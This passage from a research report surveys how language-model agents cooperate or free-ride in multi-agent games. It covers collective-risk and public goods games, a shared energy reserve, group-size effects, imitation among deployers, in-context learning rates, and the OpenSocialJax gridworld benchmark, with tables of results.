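| Risk | R | P and T | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
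| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 2 | −16 | 2 |

Below a risk of one half, the game isn't a social dilemma, since everyone does better if nobody pays. Above one half it is a Stag Hunt, where a player should pay if it expects the others to. Paying nothing remains an equilibrium at every risk below 1, because one player can add at most 40 of the 120 units needed.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. In 550 of them, six copies of one model played each other at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1, with ten games per model at each level. The table shows the average amount each player paid over the whole game. The last two columns cover all eleven levels.

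| Model | Paid at risk 0 | Paid at risk 0.1 | Paid at risk 0.9 | Games reaching the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

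Caution could explain some of the flat contributions by the models other than Grok. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a fairly risk-averse player would prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, which caution can't explain, because a contribution there lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and its fair share at every other level, which fits a very cautious player.

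Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players ended with 20 units on average and Grok's with 5. Grok's groups typically reached the target of 120 around round seven, and each player then paid another 13 units unnecessarily. Qwen's players paid 2 in almost every round until the last, when 95% of them paid nothing. All of Qwen's groups would have succeeded if the players had repeated their previous move.

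In the original experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), human groups responded to the risk, reaching the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

Reinforcement learners would probably also respond to the risk of collective failure. Merhej, Santos and colleagues studied independent learners facing a collective risk in *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (2021). Huynh and colleagues cite that paper for the point that such a risk can turn a trap of mutual defection into a coordination problem. The payoff table shows the same change from top to bottom.

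Learners could pick up on the risk through early play, as a simple calculation shows. If all players start by acting at random, they contribute 2 units a round on average, so their pool ends near 120. Against five random players, a player who contributes nothing can expect to end with about 36 units at a risk of 0.1 and 6 at a risk of 0.9. A player who contributes the fair share can expect about 19 units at the lower risk and 12 at the higher. Early experience would therefore push a learner towards contributing nothing at low risk and towards contributing at high risk, although this could change as the others learned. A frozen model never gets this experience and has to work out the difference from the text.

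### Stating the goal

The basic prompt in these games calls the pool a "climate account", says the group "must" reach its target and mentions the equal split twice, but gives the player no goal. Huynh and colleagues tested whether this wording caused the flat contributions.

Neutral wording changed little, and four of the five models still paid at zero risk. Behavior changed more when the experimenters kept the neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

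| Model, with the goal stated | Paid at risk 0 | Paid at risk 0.1 | Paid at risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna now came close to following the incentives. Claude and Gemini stopped paying at zero risk but still paid their full share at a risk of 0.1, so they treated any risk as a reason to pay. Qwen paid less at every risk level and never reached the target. Grok barely changed.

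A frozen model's response to payoffs therefore depends partly on whether the prompt gives it a goal that makes the payoffs matter. This may help explain why the models in *CoopEval* defected so reliably in one-shot games, since Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal, and only when a model played copies of itself. They didn't test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so they cannot separate the effect of having a clear goal from the effect of having a selfish one.

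Removing the two mentions of an equal split didn't reduce any model's contributions. Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units. Its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, but they exceeded it by so much that their average payoff fell by half.

### Right answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models kept paying because they couldn't work out which plan earned more. They repeated some games and questioned one player in separate calls, so the answers never entered the game. The models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. The experimenters also asked which had the higher average payoff, paying 2 every round and reaching the target or paying nothing and missing it.

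Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. All three changed their answer with the risk, but the players who gave these answers paid almost the same amount at both levels, averaging 20.1 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.3 at 0.9. Qwen always answered that paying nothing was better, which is wrong at 0.9, but still paid 18 units.

These answers don't show that the models knew their best response. The question gives two complete plans and their outcomes, while a player choosing a move has to predict what the others will do. A cautious player could also correctly say that paying nothing earns more on average and still prefer the safe plan. Even so, a model's ability to compare payoffs when asked is poor evidence that it will choose the option with the higher payoff when it plays.

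### Partners who never change

In another 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted players. Some scripts always paid 0, 2 or 4, and others copied the group's average. The model's best response is to pay nothing if its partners always pay 0, because the target is out of reach, or if they always pay 4, because they reach it without the model. If they always pay 2, its best response is to pay nothing when the risk is low and 20 in total when the risk is high.

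The table shows the average total each model paid. The last column gives the average number of units each model paid per game after the outcome was settled, in games with partners who always paid 0 or 4.

| Model | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 | Paid after the outcome was settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
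| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 13.7 |

The models paid something in every one of the 1,000 games. Paying early can make sense as a way to test how the partners play, because the model isn't told that they follow a script. After about six rounds, however, the history usually shows that the outcome can no longer change. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna then almost completely stopped paying, while Qwen and Grok continued. Some of these wasted payments could be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt doesn't show the running total.

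For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the model paid. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain half of the variation for a player who always made the best response. These models therefore adjusted much more to the past moves they could see than to the stated probability of disaster. Qwen paid most when its partners paid nothing, which was costly.

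Grok's first move alone explained 74% of the variation in its total payments. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and with 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that move. A chance difference in the first round could therefore last the whole game without any change in the weights.

### Groups of two models

Small habits matter more when different models play together, because fair shares add up to exactly the target of 120. If the other players pay only their fair shares, one skipped payment makes the group fail. Six Gemini players always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment. Groups of five Claude or five Grok players still succeeded every time with one Qwen player, because the Claude and Grok players paid more than they needed to.

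Models also contributed less when their partners were generous. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units on average beside five Grok players, compared with 19.1 beside five players of any other model. Gemini and Claude contributed 14.6 and 16.1 beside five Grok players, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full. A self-interested player would also contribute less beside generous partners, although none of these models contributed as little as it could have.

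These mixed games used only the basic prompt, and each model's players sat in a fixed block of positions, so position could have affected the results. Each combination of models, seats and risk had only ten games.

### Scarcity in a shared reserve

The frequent collapses in the GovSim benchmark (Piatti et al., 2024) don't by themselves show that scarcity causes them, because a group might drain a plentiful resource too.

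*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) includes conditions where the resource is plentiful. Four copies of one model each manage a household-like user that produces and consumes electricity. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus by day and needs 10 at night, so the group is short by 11 kWh a round. The agents can store their surplus, give it to a shared reserve, cut their demand or draw from the reserve at night. If they request more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request. The utility grid meets any remaining need, and the prompt tells the agents to limit their use of it.

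The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30. Like a fish stock, it grows fastest when it is half full and does not grow at all when empty. The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity service running throughout the run. It warns that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but doesn't tell the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's past withdrawals, and they are not told that the run lasts 24 rounds.

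The main experiment changed only how fast the reserve refills. The table gives the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell below its most productive level, counting rounds at or above that level as zero.

| Peak refill per round (the group needs 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh, plentiful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh, just enough | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
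| 10.00 kWh, scarce | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh, scarcer | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the lowest refill rate, 29 of 30 runs ended a night with an almost empty reserve. More than 90% of the electricity the agents had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run. The two conditions with enough refill show that the prompt alone doesn't make these models drain the reserve.

Scarcity changed the outcome but may have changed behaviour very little. If the group had ignored the refill rate and drawn its 11 kWh every round, the reserve would never have fallen below its starting level with a peak refill of 11 kWh or more. With a peak of 9.17 kWh, it would have run out in round ten, not counting wear on the reserve. A fixed draw would therefore produce the same threshold. The real groups took longer to empty the reserve, between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so they may have held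 back somewhat.

In the energy experiment, the models didn't cut back enough when the resource became scarce, so the reserve could collapse without any agent becoming more aggressive. In the gridworld game Gathering, by contrast, scarcity led learners to attack more.

Whether self-interested agents should cut back depends on how much they value later rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what users would do if each followed a constant policy and cared only about its own service. With a discount factor of 0.95, these users preserved the reserve in every condition. With 0.90, they drained it in the two scarce conditions, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582, close to Grok's. If the discount factor is the chance that the run continues after each round, these values mean expected runs of about 20 and 10 rounds. The models acted like impatient users, but this doesn't show how they reasoned,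 because a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same result.

Two further checks used the same ratio of need to refill as the scarcest condition. The reserve still ran down when it refilled quickly and the group's demand was higher, so slow recovery doesn't explain the depletion. Setting the models to reason harder cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help GPT or Grok. These results all come from one prompt and from groups of identical models.

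### Reasoning models and free-riding

In a public goods game, players contribute to a project that benefits everyone equally, including those who contribute nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play this game for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally.

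Players also choose between two groups each round. In one, they can spend tokens to reward or punish other members, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. The other group has no rewards or punishments. Each group runs its own project, so the incentive to contribute depends on the group's size. Each contributed token returns 0.23 to its contributor in a group of seven, 0.53 in a group of three, and 1.6 in a group of one, so a player who is alone earns the most by contributing everything.

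GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which don't reason at length before answering, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. It free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer, in 69% of its choices, and o1-preview did so in 51%.

The pattern isn't uniform. The reasoning model o3-mini free-rode in 7% of choices at its low reasoning-effort setting, never at medium, and in 30% at high. At the low setting, it mostly made middling contributions. The high setting and o1-preview were each tested in only one run, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. As in Li and Shirado's comparison, the reasoning models may also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning.

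The experiment also doesn't settle whether the reasoning models were following their incentives. Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, a player gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. A selfish player who expected this would contribute. However, models mostly preferred rewards, while people in the earlier experiment used punishment more than rewards. When o1-mini explained its choice to free-ride, it cited the lack of any enforcement in the group it had joined.

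This may explain why greater reasoning effort helped Gemini preserve the energy reserve. In a public goods game without punishment, a selfish player should contribute nothing, but a patient selfish user of the reserve should draw less from it. If reasoning moves a model towards its best response, it could reduce cooperation in the public goods game and increase it with the reserve. The evidence is thin, since greater reasoning effort didn't help the other two models preserve the reserve.

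### Group size and the return on a contribution

The two-group game shows how the number of players can change the payoff from contributing. This is a problem for any claim that larger groups of language models cooperate less, because the difference in payoff may explain the difference in cooperation.

Willis and colleagues studied groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. Having the models write their strategies in advance made such large groups affordable. In their public goods game, a player chooses each round whether to contribute. If n_c of the n players contribute, the payoff is

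payoff = n_c × k / n, plus 1 for a player who defects

with k = 2. One more contribution adds k/n to everyone's payoff, including the contributor's own. This return is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.05 in a group of forty. Since contributing means giving up 1, the net gain from defecting rises from 0.5 to 0.95. It is the same however many others contribute, so greed and fear both rise by the same amount.

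Their other two games have the same problem in less obvious forms. In the collective-risk game, each player receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and a defector gets an extra 1. Contributing therefore raises a player's payoff only if it brings the group up to the threshold. If the others each contribute half the time, this becomes much less likely as the group grows. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. Taking 2 extra units reduces the defector's own harvest in the next round, but the reduction shrinks as more agents share the loss.

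| Group size | Public goods: own return on giving up 1 | Collective risk: expected own return on giving up 1 | Common pool: own loss next round from taking 2 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The last column starts from a full stock and assumes that everyone else cooperates.

A fall in cooperation from 4 to 64 agents could therefore be a response to weaker incentives rather than to group size itself. In the public goods game, it's impossible to change the group size while holding constant both a player's return on their own contribution and the group's benefit from cooperation. If k rises in step with n, the own return stays the same. It is 0.5 for a group of four with k = 2 and for a group of 64 with k = 32. But full cooperation then pays each player 32 instead of 2, which is sixteen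 times as much.

An experiment could still separate some of these effects by testing four players with k = 2, 64 players with k = 32, and 64 players with k = 2. If cooperation were similar in the first two cases but lower in the third, group size alone would not explain the drop.

Group size may matter even when the return is the same, because strategies often depend on what others did. In the public goods game, the cooperative strategies that Gemini wrote were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had contributed in the last round. If each player independently contributes 95% of the time, three others all contribute 86% of the time, but 63 others all contribute only 4% of the time. Cooperation in a group of 64 following this kind of rule could collapse after a few defections, whatever the payoff.

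### What hundreds of agents did

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as programs that were either "Collective" or "Selfish", using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude and game, for a total of 9,216. The researchers then ran groups that mixed the two attitudes in different proportions.

Across all possible histories of a seven-round public goods game with four players, Collective strategies contributed between 39% and 68% of the time, depending on the model, and Selfish ones between 8% and 14%. The payoffs were the same, so the difference comes from the attitudes given in the instructions.

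The effect of group size depended on the game and model. In the collective-risk game, groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew. In the common-pool game, Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size, while Gemini's did well with four agents but reached only about half of the possible range of welfare with 64. In that game, two of the three models did well when instructed to serve the group, even as the individual return fell.

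Each agent in these experiments saw only how many players had cooperated, so it couldn't tell which players had defected. The results may not hold for models that choose every move themselves or can identify one another.

### Copying the most successful agents

Even if the models don't change, the people deploying them may switch to whichever one earns more. Huynh et al. and Willis et al. both simulated this by letting agents copy others, more often those with larger payoffs.

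In the shared-risk game, players at the same table face the same outcome, so a player who pays less than the others always earns more than they do on average, except when a missed target means certain loss. Suppose five Gemini players pay 20 each and one Qwen player pays 18. The pool ends at 118 and misses the target. At a risk of 0.9, Qwen's expected payoff is 2.2 and each Gemini player's is 2.0. Six Gemini players would have reached the target and earned 20 each. Qwen's habit of paying less therefore greatly reduces everyone's expected payoff, including its own, but Qwen still earns more on average than the other players at its table.

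If those six are the whole population, agents who compare payoffs tend to copy Qwen. In a population of 30 that forms tables at random, a Gemini player has a 17% chance of sharing a table with the one Qwen player. Its expected payoff is about 17, compared with Qwen's 2.2, so agents tend to copy Gemini instead.

Huynh and colleagues found this pattern using the payoffs from their actual games. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models had been chosen at random. In a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini came at only seven or eight agents. At low risk, copying favoured Qwen at both population sizes. The favoured model changed when selection was weak or when the experimenters removed one of the candidate models. The calculation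 also assumes that new models rarely enter the population.

Willis and colleagues instead kept the population at 512 and varied the number of agents in each game. Each simulated user had a model and an attitude, and could copy both from a more successful user. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

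| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, selection brought welfare down to 23%, about the level of universal defection. The lowest possible total comes when the group misses the threshold by one contributor, so a group of 64 in which everyone defects still scores 24%.

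Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some happened to consist entirely of Collective users and earned enough to be worth copying. With 64 agents per game, such groups almost never form. Similarly, in the shared-risk game, the cooperative model won only when agents could compare themselves with players in other groups. A larger population can therefore help cooperation when groups stay small, while larger groups can harm it.

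The results for groups of 64 also reflect the lower individual return, and the simulation doesn't separate this from the effect of group size on copying. The exact outcomes changed with the strength of selection, but larger groups remained more likely to do badly. The simulated users knew roughly how well others were doing and could switch models freely, so they may have copied each other faster than real users would.

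## How language models adapt over rounds without changing their weights

A frozen model can change how it plays during a game because every round adds to the text it reads. If that text affects its play in some of the ways that weight updates affect a reinforcement learner's, findings about learning rates, exploration and changing partners could also apply to frozen models.

### When a change in play counts as adaptation

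Run and Ding propose a test in which an experimenter gives the model the same current situation with two different histories. The experimenter checks whether the model's choices differ and whether the difference raises its return in the task each history describes. Their survey leaves out adaptation among several agents, but the test is easy to apply to games.

Suppose a model plays one more round of the Stag Hunt from the first section with a partner who has either always cooperated or always defected, and who does the same again. The model passes if it cooperates with the cooperator, earning 4 instead of 3, and defects against the defector, earning 1 instead of 0. The same two replies would fail in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They still depend on the history, but cooperating with the cooperator earns 3 when defecting would have earned 4. Qwen's failure in the shared-risk game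 was larger, since it contributed the most when its partners contributed nothing.

Run and Ding also suggest measuring two differences in return. The return with the history minus the return with an empty context measures how much the history helps. The return with only valid records minus the return with out-of-date records added measures how easily old evidence misleads the agent. Few of the studies of language models in games report either difference.

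### Learning rate

Researchers can calculate a learning rate for a frozen model by finding the value of α that best predicts its choices.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly picks between options with unknown chances of paying out. The models chose between two planets for 100 rounds, answering with a single letter each time. The prompt included all earlier choices and results. Each condition had 200 runs. The fitted learning rates were between 0.17 and 0.33 when one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and between 0.09 and 0.22 when both paid out 25% of the time.

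These values are similar to the ones theorists give to Q-learners. The fitted rule also made choices almost as predictable as the fit allowed, equivalent to a temperature of 0.2 in the Boltzmann rule. But it doesn't explain all of the play. Suppose a model has settled on one planet and still values the other at zero, its starting value. If the chosen planet pays out 75% of the time, the rule makes the model switch in about 2% of rounds, close to what DeepSeek and Gemini did. At 25%, the rule makes it switch in about 22% of rounds, but with the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. They were probably repeating their last choice out of something like habit, which a learning rate can't capture. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to the formula.

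A rule can also fit better than its rivals and still fit badly. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a repeated game between an employee, who works or shirks, and an employer, who inspects or doesn't. The language model was the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adjusted to its play. Sohail and colleagues fitted three learning rules to the choices:

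- **reinforcement learning**, which uses only the player's own payoffs
- **fictitious play**, which responds to how often the opponent has made each choice
- **influence play**, which also allows for the effect of the player's moves on the opponent

With an ordinary prompt, a reinforcement-learning model fitted the behaviour of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best. But simulated learners with the fitted settings worked in 66% and 59% of rounds respectively, while the language models themselves worked in 1.4% and 4.8%. The two language models had hardly changed their behaviour, so there was little learning to fit.

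Sohail and colleagues then asked the models to predict the opponent's choice before making their own. The best-fitting rule became fictitious play for DeepSeek and influence play for GPT-4.1, and simulations now came close to the models' actual play. Unlike a Q-learner's update rule, which is part of its program, the rule that best describes a language model can change with one instruction, even though the weights stay the same.

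Language models also adapt using different inputs from Q-learners. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) derives update equations from models' moves and written reasoning in repeated games. The equations include the number of rounds left and how far the other players' moves are above or below the cooperative level. A Q-learner's update has no term for the rounds left, so it couldn't produce the last-round drop in cooperation that Affonso found in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1.

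### Good news and bad news

Some early work found that models learn more from some outcomes than from others. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports a learning rate of 0.87 after results better than expected and 0.10 after results worse than expected. If a machine paid 50 cents half the time, a learner with these rates would come to value a play at about 45 cents instead of the true average of 25, because each win would almost cancel the effect of earlier losses. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) cites earlier evidence that models update more on feedback that confirms what they already believed. In its own tests, learning rules with separate learning rates for confirming and contradicting results, separate temperatures, or both were the best fit more often than rules with a single learning rate and a single temperature.

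In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation but rarely cooperated after a defection, so one bad result was generally enough to change its next move. A model that treated its partner like a slot machine would be slower to stop cooperating. The models in the two 2024 papers are much older, which might explain some of the difference. But a defection also differs from a losing spin because it reveals something about a player who will move again, and the model's training data includes a great deal about how to respond to defection.

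This makes it doubtful that a frozen model has a single learning rate across tasks. It also means that the earlier finding that unequal learning rates can end cooperation has no clear counterpart for frozen models. No study here pairs two language models that respond to outcomes at measurably different speeds, with everything else held the same.

### Exploration

Bandit tests show why sampling temperature is a poor substitute for a learner's exploration.

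In the study by Wang and colleagues, raising Gemini's temperature from 0 to 2 with the looser sampling setting cut its choices of the better planet from 98% to 65% and its rewards from 74 to 50 per 100 rounds. Gemini switched after 51% of losses and 32% of wins. The switches after losses could be a search for something better. About 2% of its answers were invalid. DeepSeek still hardly ever switched at the same settings.

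*DORA Explorer* (2026) describes the same two failures. At temperatures up to 1, the model often committed early to a worse option, in some settings in up to 95% of runs. At higher temperatures it did so less often, but it couldn't stick with a good option either. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0 during the run, much as gridworld experimenters lower epsilon, improved the results, but the model still didn't reliably settle on the best option.

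Deliberate exploration is a closer counterpart. A model can try an option because its result is unknown. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled on a poor option early unless the prompt told them to explore, which suggests that they don't infer the need to explore on their own. It also reports that GPT-4 could explore when told to but struggled to tell options apart when their payoffs were close. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) likewise describes greedy choice as the default for most models.

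Exploration could end cooperation between learners by correcting out-of-date value estimates, which a model with the payoffs in its prompt rarely has, or by producing random defections that partners then answered. Random defections can still have this effect between frozen models. If two copies of a model replied only to each other's last move, at the rates Affonso measured for Claude Opus 4.6, each would fail to return cooperation about 7% of the time and would cooperate after a defection only about 5% of the time. Even if both began by cooperating, cooperation would fall to about 59% by round ten and approach 41% in a longer game. The calculation is only an illustration, since the rates are averages over several games, but it shows that occasional defections can reduce cooperation without any change in weights or value estimates.

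### Stored experience

In Leibo and colleagues' gridworld experiments, agents defected less when they had a larger replay buffer, the store of recorded moves they train on. The closest thing a frozen model has to a replay buffer is the history in its prompt.

Records of past attempts can help a model a lot. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository or a database. Without any memory of earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best method of putting records of past attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%. With these records, the model looked up less about the environment, presumably because the records already covered it, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. The model worked alone, so these results don't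 directly measure cooperation. Relying on past successes in this way would still be a problem with partners, because a model that stops checking won't detect when a partner changes.

A move can still affect a learner's weights after it is discarded from the buffer, but a round that drops out of a frozen model's prompt no longer affects the model unless someone has summarised it. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares models with a simple rule that favours whichever option earned the highest average payoff within a memory window. The rule weights all rounds in the window equally and ignores earlier ones. By contrast, for a learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1, the latest reward makes up 10% of the estimate and one from nine updates earlier about 4%.

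Some agents write themselves notes containing conclusions, which may be wrong, whereas a buffer contains only events. In the gridworld tests of Guo and colleagues, agents see their own apples but not how much their partners' cleaning contributed to them. Some therefore attributed a good score to harvesting and planned to do more of it. The delayed-reward experiment of Hughes and colleagues showed that simple learners also have trouble connecting actions with distant consequences. Their errors are spread across many small updates, but a language model can write its error in a single sentence and reread it at every step of the next trial.

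### Partners who change too

Non-stationarity carries over most directly to frozen models, because it comes from the other players. If a Stag Hunt partner cooperates for eight rounds and then defects for two, a model that averages the whole history expects cooperation 80% of the time and should cooperate, while a model that looks only at the last two rounds should defect. The right choice depends on whether the partner has changed its strategy or made two mistakes, and the model may not be able to tell from the history alone.

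Some frozen models handle adaptive opponents well. Sohail and colleagues had them play 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters, against programs that each used one of three depths of reasoning about the player. GPT-5 outscored people at every level and did better against the deeper opponents, while DeepSeek did worse against them. But each language-model game had only one type of opponent, while the human players met all three in turn. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can identify the type of opponent it faces, but doesn't test whether it would adjust if the opponent changed. A partner trained to exploit in-context updating could also deliberately mislead it.

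### Five trials with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax*, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, combines all these elements. Its two games are versions of the gridworlds Cleanup and Harvest. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each aims only to maximise its own score.

The important rules vary between episodes, and the agents have to discover them. In OpenCleanup, agents make tools by picking up two items in order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs work, each on a certain kind of waste, which allows about 58 million sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it gives and how fast it grows back, with about 60 million possibilities. The prompt does explain the dilemma itself, including that nothing grows back in a patch that agents have eaten bare.

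Guo and colleagues tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model. The table compares the first trial of OpenCleanup with the average of the four later trials, and shows what the agents knew and earned in OpenHarvest.

| Model | Steps spent exploring: first trial, later | First apple eaten at step: first trial, later | Harvest payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at their best-paying stage | Average Harvest return |
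|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31%, 1% | 157, 47 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30%, 3% | 145, 74 | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33%, 4% | 142, 94 | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27%, 3% | 170, 75 | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27%, 2% | 237, 153 | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22%, 1% | 209, 179 | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33%, 11% | 299, 188 | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
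| Qwen3.5-4B | 15%, 10% | 390, 257 | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |

In OpenCleanup, agents learned nearly all of their tool recipes in the first two trials, then mostly stopped testing. This looks like a gridworld learner whose exploration rate falls during training, except that the agents chose their tests deliberately and needed hundreds of steps instead of millions. The prompt encouraged exploration by listing it as one of the four things an agent may be working on. Knowledge didn't always lead to better play. By the end of OpenHarvest, GPT-6 Sol knew slightly more of the payoffs than Claude Opus 5.5 but ate far fewer apples at the right time.

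#### Fewer cleaners

For nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues measure this with the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give about 2.2.

A falling number of cleaners can mean efficient specialisation or free-riding, so they also counted the total waste cleared. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept clearing a lot of waste, and their returns held up or rose. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less, as one would expect from free-riding. One GPT-6 Luna agent wrote after the second trial, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Cleaning spread to more agents only with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B,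 probably because it took longer to master the tools.

#### Empty orchards

In every OpenHarvest trial, every team ate the last apple before time ran out. Most models did so early and got no better with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchards alive much longer. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial, then began to fail sooner. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that leaving apples to regrow wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

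The rivals in that note were copies of the same model. Each saw others taking apples and stopped holding back, which gave the others more reason to do the same. Each agent's environment was therefore non-stationary, even though no weights changed.

#### Five different models together

Guo and colleagues also put Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies.

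In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. One of its notes ends, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The team that mixed Claude with weaker models emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker models did alone, and Claude's advantage disappeared.

### Learning effect or incentive effect

The payoffs were the same in all five trials, so the changes between trials are learning effects, as this report has used the term so far. But the changes seem to have gone in the direction the incentives favored.

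To measure the incentives, Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna play both games with some agents told to care about the group and others only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, they found greed but no fear. An agent earns more by harvesting if the other four clean, but it earns more by cleaning if nobody else does, because otherwise no apples grow. This matches the game of Chicken, where each player should do the opposite of what the others do, so it makes sense for a few agents to end up doing the cleaning. OpenHarvest had both greed and fear, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the selfish agents earned more no matter how many others held back.

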